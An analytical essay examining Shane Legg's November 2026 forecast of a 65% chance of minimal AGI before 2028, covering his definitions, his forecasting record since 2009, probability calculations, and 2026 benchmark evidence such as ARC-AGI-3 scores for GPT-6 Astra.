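# Shane Legg's November 2026 forecast of minimal AGI before 2028

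## What Legg said and what he means by minimal AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the broad range of cognitive abilities that people have. Researchers disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI, which partly explains why their forecasts differ. Shane Legg, co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for the lowest level, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. On 25 November 2026, he wrote on the social network X that there was a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028.

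Someone there had asked Legg whether his timeline had changed. A timeline is a person's estimate of how likely a given level of AI is to arrive by a given date. Legg replied that minimal AGI was "over 50% likely" before 2028, then gave the 65% figure and said he would speak the next day to someone tracking the key metrics.

Legg gave the field its name. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg as its last author, he suggested "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used the words in a 1997 paper. Legg is also managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays and debate on AGI that Google DeepMind launched on 16 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The forum turned to AGI and jobs soon after his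 posts.

The forecast consists of an event, a deadline and a probability, and the deadline is the clearest of the three. "Before 2028" means by 31 December 2027, about 13 months after the posts. Legg had held to even odds since 2009, but his earlier statements used the looser phrase "by 2028", which can mean by the end of 2028. If he meant that, the new forecast is earlier as well as more confident.

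Legg's 65% estimate leaves a 35% chance that minimal AGI arrives later or never. If it doesn't arrive before 2028, that wouldn't refute the forecast, because well-calibrated 65% forecasts still miss about one time in three. His first answer, "over 50%", could have meant anything from slightly better than a coin toss to near certainty, so 65% is much more informative.

In the posts, Legg did not define minimal AGI, name the metrics, describe a model that turns them into a probability, or explain why he had raised his estimate from 50%. He was about to hear from somebody who follows the metrics, so the 65% looks like a working estimate that he was ready to revise. Readers have to look for his definition of minimal AGI in what he has said and written elsewhere.

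### The typical person as the bar

Legg explained the term at length in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a December 2025 interview with Hannah Fry for Google DeepMind: The Podcast. He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argued that an AI below this standard would still fail at things we expect of people, so it would be too early to call it general. He did not set the standard much higher because many people would then fail to meet it, and yet we credit people with general intelligence.

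Later in the interview, he described minimal AGI as the point at which an AI no longer fails at cognitive tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person. This definition differs slightly because it depends on our expectations of people rather than on a score.

Legg thinks of AGI as a moment in history, when machines come to belong in a similar category to human intelligence, and he pointed out that the typical person is not going to be a Mozart or find the successor to quantum theory. Some people instead define AGI by the economic growth or social change it would bring. Legg does not, so his 65% is not a forecast of economic upheaval by the end of 2027, although an economic model he co-wrote uses its own definition of minimal AGI.

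Legg's wording has been stable. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he described AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can, "possibly more". So a looser definition is not an obvious explanation for the higher number in 2026, though the posts alone are not enough to rule it out.

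Legg thought the AI systems of December 2025 fell short of minimal AGI because their abilities were uneven. They surpassed experts at some tasks but failed at others that most people find easy. He told Fry that they spoke some 150 languages and knew things about the suburb of a small New Zealand town where he grew up. But they were poor at continual learning, which means gradually picking up new skills over a long period, as anyone starting a new job has to do. They were also weak at visual reasoning. They often failed to allow for perspective, as a person would, when a blue car looked smaller than a red one because it was farther away. They also had trouble saying how many lines left a given node in a diagram, which a person would work out by looking at each line in turn and counting.

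Legg saw no fundamental obstacle in any of this. He thought some gaps needed particular kinds of data, while continual learning probably needed new architecture, such as a store for recent experience and a process that trains the underlying model on what is stored. He guessed that the long tail of such failures would take two years to clear, though it might take as little as one or as many as five. Two years from that interview is December 2027.

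### From minimal AGI to superintelligence

Legg's next level after minimal AGI is full AGI, an AI that can also do what the most capable people have done, such as inventing theories in physics and writing symphonies or great literature. He separates the two levels because researchers could build an AI capable of ordinary cognition without having found everything that extraordinary cognition requires. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The level after that is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI well beyond human ability across the board. Legg told Fry that he had tried several times to define ASI properly, but every attempt had significant problems.

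Legg does not always specify whether he means minimal or full AGI. In the essay that launched the DeepMind Institute, he and his fellow directors Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin. That definition is much closer to full AGI, whereas Legg's 65% forecast is only for minimal AGI. They wrote that existing systems still failed at some basic tasks and that they expected those gaps to close soon.

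An older scheme, which Legg helped write, has more levels. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine accounts of AGI and related ideas, including Legg's, and replaced the single threshold with a grid. The grid has two dimensions: performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. The levels for general systems are as follows.

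| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Status in the 2023 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Not yet achieved |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Not yet achieved |
| Virtuoso AGI | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Not yet achieved |
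| ASI | Better than all humans | Not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues put Legg's definition at the level of Competent AGI, but the match is only approximate because their percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. An AI's written English, for example, would be compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Most people cannot program, so an AI that was hopeless at code could still match the typical person and count as a minimal AGI in the words Legg used with Fry. Programming is one of the tasks for Competent AGI, however, and there the AI is compared with the median programmer.

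In another respect Competent AGI is the easier target, because a system has to reach the standard only on most tasks. Legg told Fry that failing any task in his suite would disqualify a system. AI systems have been strongest at skilled work such as coding and mathematics and weakest at some things nearly everyone can do, so his strictness about ordinary tasks probably matters more for the forecast.

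In the same paper, Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so a minimal AGI need not be conscious or think like a human. They leave out physical tasks, so it need not control a robot. They do require metacognitive tasks, which include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. The system must demonstrate these abilities but need not be deployed, because law, ethics or custom may delay the use of a technically capable system. If Legg's forecast follows that last principle, an AI that its developer never releases could fulfil his forecast.

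According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that the grid treats generality as either narrow or general. They proposed five grades based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent masters. The same objection applies to Legg's forecast. If AI could do 97% of what a typical person can do at the end of 2027, the forecast would count as a miss, just as it would at 60%.

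Legg returned to the definitions in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), written with thirteen co-authors, including Gabriel. They use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Competent AGI. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, since existing models already are. They are more cautious about dates than Legg was in his posts, writing that AGI may come within a decade or less but may also take longer than a few years.

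They care little about the exact threshold, and their reason is mathematical. Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the co-authors, proposed a universal measure of intelligence in 2007. It scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment together with its rewards, V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every computable environment. On this measure intelligence is a continuum, with no natural break at the human level. Nobody can compute the score exactly, so nobody can use it to decide whether a particular system is an AGI, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as formal background.

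Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, a higher bar than the 2023 definition by Morris and colleagues, which required it to outperform every individual human. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, an ASI would reliably beat them and take perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models, new technical paradigms, big collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Genewein (2026) presented the same four routes to a wider audience in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute published six days before Legg's posts.

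### The test Legg proposes

Legg defines minimal AGI in terms of what people can typically do, and he described to Fry how to test for it. Testers would assemble a suite of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how people typically perform. The AI would attempt all of them, and if it failed any, it would not be a minimal AGI.

If an AI passed the suite, a team of people would then search for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. Legg would give them one to a few months and let them look inside the system and do whatever else they liked. A single such task would disqualify the AI. If the team found none, Legg would accept that minimal AGI had arrived for most practical purposes, because failures had become so hard to find.

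The search is meant to address a weakness in fixed lists of tasks. Fry asked Legg about other tests, such as a long exam across academic subjects or turning $100,000 into $1 million. Legg answered that a trading algorithm might make the money but be able to do nothing else, and that many people would struggle to make it. Developers might likewise build a system that did every task on a list but failed at something basic that was not on it. It is harder to prepare for a team that can invent new tasks. Morris and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in 2023, a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

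However, while a single ordinary task that the AI cannot do proves that it falls short, a team that finds no such task may have lacked the skill or time to find one. Three people with a month and three hundred with six months could reach different conclusions about the same system, and Legg did not say how large the team should be.

### What remains vague

Morris and colleagues, including Legg himself, noted that Legg's definition does not make clear which tasks and which people it refers to. By 2026, he and his colleagues had partly answered both questions, though their answers sometimes differed.

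The 2023 paper compares AI with adults who have the relevant skill. *From AGI to ASI* uses the median of today's humans, so that the bar does not rise as technology makes people more capable. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. Excluding adults with less schooling presumably raises the median. They would also give people and AI the same instructions and the same access to tools. The 2023 paper had left the question of tools open. This matters because a person with a search engine or an AI assistant is harder to match than a person with a pencil.

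If "typical" means the median person at each task, an AI that met that standard at every task would also be better rounded than almost any actual person. Burnell and colleagues would score a system on ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. A system above the human median on all ten is the closest thing in their paper to a minimal AGI, although they do not call it that. Few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities correlate, so the true share is larger, but it must be well short of half.

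The choice of tasks is just as open. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI covers the cognitive tasks that most humans typically perform. Legg spoke of what people *can* typically do, which includes much more. Few people regularly learn newly invented card games, for example, but nearly everyone could learn one. Slow tasks are also hard to test. Legg's example of a missing ability was growing into a job, which can take a person a year, so a team with two months to search could test it only indirectly.

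In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues found existing benchmarks insufficient for the purpose. They saw large gaps in the coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests were also public, so their answers might have been in an AI's training data. They were working with academics on private replacements. Eight months before Legg referred to the "key metrics", his own colleagues did not think a full set of adequate ones existed. He did not say whether he meant the new tests or something else.

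Suppose the suite has 5,000 tasks and the AI succeeds at each with a probability of 99.9%. Its chance of passing every task is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or less than 1%, and no human would pass them all either. Taken literally, the rule that any failure disqualifies would exclude everybody. A workable version has to compare success rates over repeated attempts, and Legg's requirement that testers know typical human performance suggests such a comparison. Morris and colleagues declined to name a pass mark, but thought it would be a very high percentage of the tasks and probably not 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too. Averages can also hide weaknesses. An AI could score above the human median for reasoning as a whole and still fail badly at one kind of everyday reasoning, which is the kind of failure Legg's searchers would be looking for.

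Legg did not say in the posts or the interview who should judge whether minimal AGI has been achieved. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the scores, but they do not propose one. Claims made in autumn 2026 show what can happen without one. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Constantin reported that Legg told the *Financial Times* that same month that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved.

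## Legg's own forecasts since 2009

In the December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast, Hannah Fry told Legg that he had been "incredibly consistent" for over a decade in giving AGI a 50-50 chance by 2028. Legg confirmed that number for minimal AGI, and they traced it to a 2009 post on his blog. The post includes the year 2028, but not as the date for even odds. Since 2009, Legg has kept to roughly the same years but changed the wording, the spread and some of the reasons for his forecast.

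| Date | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Most likely year about 2025, average 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2011, blog | "Human level AGI" | Log-normal distribution, most likely year 2025, average 2028 |
| February 2022 | AGI | About 50% "somewhere around 2030-ish" |
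| October 2023 | AGI, meaning what people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028, best guess about two years away |

Legg was at University College London when he wrote the 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, as an annual review of his predictions. He had predicted 2025 for ten years. When he tried to put numbers on his beliefs, he found that 2025 was the mode, the single most likely year. The mean was 2028, because the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average. He said he had not become more pessimistic. He also predicted that sceptics would deny that AGI had arrived when it did, and in September 2026 he was among those denying that it had arrived.

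In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the range was too narrow. He argued that if people with similar knowledge would give very different dates, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as one expert who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends all at once. Those he had asked gave estimates like his own, though he admitted that his sample was quite likely biased. I think Shulman had the stronger argument if Legg based his 90% only on the views of a few like-minded colleagues.

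In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a much wider range than he had in 2009. He left 10% for dates after 2050, whereas in 2009 he had left only about 5% for dates after 2036, assuming he split the 10% outside his range evenly between early and late dates. Yet at the end of 2011 he wrote that his prediction was unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, in a blog post that Patel later read back to him in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023). A log-normal is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail towards late dates, but with the mode and mean he gave, it puts less than 1% after 2050. The interview answers and the blog post can't both be exact descriptions of what he believed, so any calculation from either is rough.

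### Why he expected AGI in the 2020s

Growth in computing power is the one reason Legg gave in both 2009 and 2023. In 2009 he plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years, using their scores on LINPACK, a standard test in which a machine solves linear equations. He predicted about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and thought 10^20 was likely before 2030. He thought computing power would then probably not limit AGI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would also help with that, because researchers could use them in the search and because they could run less efficient algorithms.

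Legg based his expectations for the algorithms partly on neuroscientists' evidence that the brain uses temporal-difference learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a learner keeps correcting its predictions of reward. He took this as a hint that the same method could be part of a working AGI. He saw the cortex as the hard part, and doubted that neuroscientists would understand it well enough to help AGI designers for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role within ten years, and his candidates included deep belief networks and liquid computation. Neither became the basis of today's systems, but large networks that learn to predict sequences arguably filled that role roughly on his schedule.

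When Patel asked Legg in 2023 how he had arrived at his date so early, Legg gave a different account. He said he had formed his view around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, although the 2009 post implies a start around 1999. He took from Kurzweil the idea that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. This would make scalable algorithms more valuable, so people would look harder for them. Better algorithms would then make data and computing more valuable and attract more investment. He also calculated that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected this to be the first step towards AGI, and by 2023 he thought it had been taken.

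Legg did not mention the growth of data in his 2009 post, and he did not cite neuroscience when he gave Patel his reasons for the date. He may have held both views all along. But if his reasons changed while the date did not, either the date rests on computing power, which he cited both times, or he has become anchored to his earlier estimate.

The dates for two of Legg's secondary predictions have passed. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations per second around 2020. That year's fastest, Japan's Fugaku, reached about 4.4 × 10^17 on LINPACK, and an American machine, Frontier, passed 10^18 in 2022. At the end of 2011 Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems it had not met before. By the end of 2019 researchers had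 rudimentary versions of the separate abilities but had not combined them. DeepMind's Gato came closest in 2022, with a single model for text, images, video games and robot control, though not sound. Both predictions were good for their time but about two years early, though two cases are too few to justify adding two years to all his forecasts.

### Whether the event or the deadline moved

In 2009 Legg did not define "roughly human level AGI". In the 2011 interview he called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Between the 2023 and 2025 interviews he renamed what he was forecasting but kept the same definition. It is hard to tell whether his earlier forecasts used that definition too. In 2025 he reserved the phrase "fully to human level" for full AGI. If he meant full AGI in 2009, his date for it has slipped from 2028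 into the early 2030s. I think he meant something closer to minimal AGI, because he included the word "roughly".

Legg did change his mind, or at least his emphasis, about what AGI would lead to. He told Patel that human-level machine intelligence would transform the economy because machines could then do the cognitive tasks that people do at work. Two years later he told Fry that minimal AGI would not necessarily revolutionize the world.

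Legg's forecast has also shifted slightly. In February 2022 he told Fry that he had "always felt" the chance of AGI was about 50-50 somewhere around 2030, according to *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022). If AGI did not come within a decade, he said, it might take three decades or so. The 2030 date was later than the one on his blog, but by October 2023 he had returned to 2028.

Legg's remarks leave unclear whether "by 2028" includes that year. In 2023 he joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, which implies a deadline of the end of 2028. In December 2025, however, his best guess was about two years, or around the end of 2027. How far his estimate rose in November 2026 depends on which deadline he meant.

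Legg's central date has stayed within about two years since 2009, but his probabilities have changed more than the dates suggest.

### Why keeping the same number is a change of mind

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening within five years, and two years pass without it. Only three years are left, so the chance should fall unless there has been encouraging news. To keep saying 50%, the forecaster has to become more optimistic about those three years.

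A hazard rate makes this precise. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant h per year, the chance that the event happens within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−ht)

In October 2023, about 5.2 years remained until the end of 2028, so a 50% chance of AGI by then required a hazard rate of 0.13 a year. At that rate, the chance would have fallen to 34% by December 2025, but Legg still said 50%. Although his forecast sounded unchanged, he had raised his estimate of the hazard rate to about 0.23 a year. This may have been quite reasonable, because AI improved a great deal in those two years.

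Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, combines the same two kinds of evidence. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and who learns each year only how much research and computing has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. The lack of success makes AGI less likely to arrive soon, while rapid growth in the inputs makes it more likely. This reasoning also applies to minimal AGI, although Legg has far more evidence than the isolated person would. Davidson's probabilities don't apply, because his AGI has to match any human at virtually any cognitive task for no more than the human would cost.

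We can calculate the probability that Legg's older forecasts leave for the 401 days from 25 November 2026 to the end of 2027.

**The 2011 distribution.** I assume that the log-normal starts on 1 January 2012, the day after the blog post, that 2025 and 2028 mean the first day of each year, and that the event is the same one as in November 2026. The mode is then 13 years from the start and the mean is 16. For a log-normal with parameters μ and σ,

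mode = e^(μ − σ²) and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(3σ²/2) = 16/13, so σ is about 0.37 and μ is about 2.70. The median is e^μ, or 14.9 years, which puts it in early December 2026. The chance of arrival before 2028 is 57%.

Under Legg's 2011 distribution, the chance of AGI before 2028 was 57%, but 49.8 percentage points of that were for arrival by 25 November 2026. AGI had not arrived by then, so we divide the remaining 7.6 points by 50.2%, the chance that it would not have arrived by that date. This gives about a 15% chance of arrival in the rest of the period before 2028.

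This result depends little on the assumptions about dates. It is 14% if the curve starts in 2010, and also 14% if 2025 and 2028 mean the middle of each year, although the median then moves to mid-2027. The wider range from the 2011 interview lowers it more. If the probability rises in a straight line from 10% by 2018 to 50% by 2028, the result is about 8%.

I take the December 2025 forecast of "50% by 2028" to mean by the end of 2028, about three years after the interview. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that works out to 0.23 a year. If minimal AGI hasn't arrived after 11 months, this rate gives a 22% chance that it arrives between then and the end of 2027. A 65% chance over the same period requires a rate of about 0.96 a year, roughly four times as high.

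The step from 50% to 65% is larger than it sounds because the old 50% covered three years and the new 65% covers 13 months. If the rate implied by the new forecast continued through 2028, the chance of minimal AGI by the end of that year would be 87%, which is the number to compare with the old 50%.

A 65% chance is odds of about 1.9 to 1. To reach that from even odds, Legg would need evidence that is about 1.9 times as likely if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 as it is if it doesn't. Starting from 22%, he would need evidence about seven times as likely, and from 15%, about ten times.

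The 15% and 22% figures apply to someone who learned nothing after making the earlier forecast except that AGI had not arrived. For the 2011 distribution, that means ignoring nearly everything that has happened in modern AI. The figures therefore don't show that Legg should have given either probability.

### When the hazard rate rises

A constant hazard rate suits events such as radioactive decay, where an atom that has survived for a year is no closer to decaying than it was before. But AI systems get closer to minimal AGI as researchers fix their weaknesses. If the hazard rate starts low and rises with progress, we would roughly expect a year without AGI, so it should lower the forecast less than it would under a constant rate.

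How much this helps depends on the deadline. I tried a rate that starts at zero in December 2025 and rises linearly, keeping the total chance at 50%.

| Earlier forecast | Chance left for the period up to the end of 2027 | Strength of evidence needed to reach 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 log-normal | 15% | About 10 times |
| 50% by end of 2028, constant rate | 22% | About 7 times |
| 50% by end of 2028, rising rate | 22% | About 7 times |
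| 50% by end of 2027, constant rate | 31% | About 4 times |
| 50% by end of 2027, rising rate | 42% | About 3 times |

If Legg's 50% ran to the end of 2027, a rising rate makes his change of mind look fairly modest. The old forecast would still have left a 42% chance, and the average rate needed for 65% is about twice the rate his old forecast implied. If the 50% ran to the end of 2028, a rising rate makes almost no difference, because it moves probability out of 2026 but much of it goes to 2028, after the new deadline. A steeper rise would make the gap larger. The hazard rate also rises in the 2011 log-normal, from a little under 0.01 a year at the start of 2018 to 0.14 a year in late 2026, and that distribution leaves the smallest chance in the table.

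A stronger objection to all of these calculations is that progress need not follow a schedule set in advance. The hazard rate should depend on how much is left of the long tail of failures that Legg described to Fry, which people can test. If researchers had fixed at least half of those failures by November 2026, his forecast was on track for the end of 2027 and 65% would be a natural figure, but it would be hard to justify if the same gaps were still there.

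### What one person's record can show

Fry ended the 2025 episode by saying that Legg has had a habit of being right. Nobody can know yet whether he is right about AGI. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 65% likely happen about 65% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts that have come true or failed. Legg has made at least six forecasts of AGI since 2009, but they all concern more or less the same event. If it happens in 2027, they will all look good, so they count as close to one forecast.

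Legg's 2011 distribution gave a 43% chance of AGI before 2026. AGI did not arrive by then, as Legg himself said, but the distribution made that the slightly more likely outcome. His most likely year has therefore passed, and we have learned only a little about how good a forecaster he is.

Whether minimal AGI arrives by the end of 2027 will be only limited evidence of how good Legg's forecast was. Suppose another forecaster gives it a 20% chance, compared with Legg's 65%. If it arrives, that outcome was 3.25 times as likely on Legg's forecast as on the other, and if it doesn't, that outcome was 2.3 times as likely on the other forecast. Either result should shift our trust somewhat, but a reader who started with a strong preference for one forecaster could reasonably keep it.

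The record shows that Legg settled on his date before the excitement of the last few years. He was writing about the 2020s when, as he recalled in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, researchers would roll their eyes at the idea of AGI and walk away. If AGI does arrive around 2028, he will deserve credit for taking the growth of computing seriously so early. Kurzweil will deserve some of that credit too, since Legg took much of the argument from him. For the same reason, their agreement is not independent evidence. There is also a selection effect. Interviewers ask Legg about his old prediction because it now looks plausible, and they have little reason to look up people who confidently predicted AGI for 2010.

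Legg's November forecast is more interesting because he had given nearly the same answer for so long. One impressive demonstration probably wouldn't have been enough to change it. He can presumably also see unreleased models at Google DeepMind, which could give him good reasons that outsiders lack. But he has spent his career trying to build AGI and helps run a company that sells AI, so he also has a stake in the answer.

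## Tests of AI against what a typical person can do

Legg's 65% estimate depends heavily on how much of ordinary cognition AI systems still couldn't do in late 2026. In his December 2025 interview on Google DeepMind: The Podcast, he named continual learning and visual reasoning as weaknesses of AI systems. He also expected them to become "a lot more reliable" over the next few years, so he presumably found them too unreliable then.

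In a March 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure such gaps. They would calculate the percentage of people an AI outperforms on each of the ten faculties they list. They think an AI below the human median on even one faculty would struggle in at least some real situations. The paper shows three sets of these percentages, all for hypothetical systems. For real systems, we have to rely on tests that other people designed, mostly for other purposes.

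### Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored two real models in a similar way. They defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score has ten components, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of evidence on how people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate. Each component is worth 10 points, which an AI earns by doing tasks like those in human intelligence tests.

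| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A score of 100 requires mastering everything on the list, including calculus, so a minimal AGI could score lower. But GPT-5 lost most of its points on things people find easy. Its total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, with no gain in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

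The scores support what Legg told Fry two months later. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which covers continual learning. Within visual processing, it earned half the points for perception and none for reasoning, so it could often recognize what was in a picture but not work anything out from it. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 on retrieval, which covers part of reliability because it includes not making things up.

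These numbers are about a year old. The project's website lists scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for any 2026 model, so newer evidence has to come from other sources.

### The same weaknesses in 2026

**Continual learning.** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a new kind of memory for Codex, its coding tool. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window filled up, earlier models summarized the work so far, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model can keep notes from one window to the next and search older windows for details missing from the notes.

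Astra's notes are a version of the store that Legg thought continual learning would need, but they don't change the model itself. Notes can preserve a fact or a procedure. It is less clear that they can preserve a skill that people learn through practice and could not fully write down, such as telling from a customer's wording that a complaint is serious.

Researchers disagree about how much such notes should count. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a strength that makes up for a missing ability, and their main example is using long context windows in place of long-term memory. They argue that this fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge it by what it accomplishes. I think their approach fits Legg's definition better, because he asks what an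 agent can do. But it doesn't settle whether Astra with its notes would do a job as well in its sixth week as a new employee would.

**Visual reasoning.** GPT-5's score of zero is probably out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Both tasks require a model to find things on a screen and work out what to do about them. But neither separately tests the problems Legg described, such as allowing for perspective or counting the lines that leave a node in a diagram. A model can also misread many screens and still finish a game.

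Burnell and colleagues note that a system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps. A single benchmark score can't distinguish this unreliability from a lack of ability. An agent that completes 60% of the tasks may always succeed at the same 60%, or it may have a 60% chance of succeeding at each one. Only repeated attempts at the same tasks would show which is true.

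Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*). This was a prediction, but the search he had in mind is close to the one Legg proposed.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation builds benchmarks to find gaps between how people and AI learn. Its latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI.

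The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means only that at least two people beat each game. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game they saw. ARC Prize published all 342 attempts at the 25 public games. By my count, players finished 145 of those attempts, or 42%, and in 15 of the 25 games most of those who tried did not finish.

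An AI's score depends on how far it gets and how many actions it takes. For each level, ARC Prize compares the AI's number of actions with the median among people who completed that level. An AI scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than each level's median. The typical person falls well short of 100% because they don't finish most of the games.

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses (the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its moves). The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and cover six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

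| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it grew long. OpenAI had pressed for both settings in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had been losing its hidden reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The model also lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI enabled both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote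 about a sixth as much text.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is mostly due to memory. I think The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives Astra too little credit for the higher score, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a notebook would also do worse. Legg's definition is about an agent, and OpenAI's customers can use Astra with its reasoning kept, so 99.9% is the more relevant score for his forecast.

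The lower score is still informative because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and because Astra evidently did not always write down what it would need later. More reasoning mostly helped Astra under those conditions, but made little difference when its earlier reasoning was kept. This suggests that Astra spent much of its effort under the standard conditions rediscovering what it had already known.

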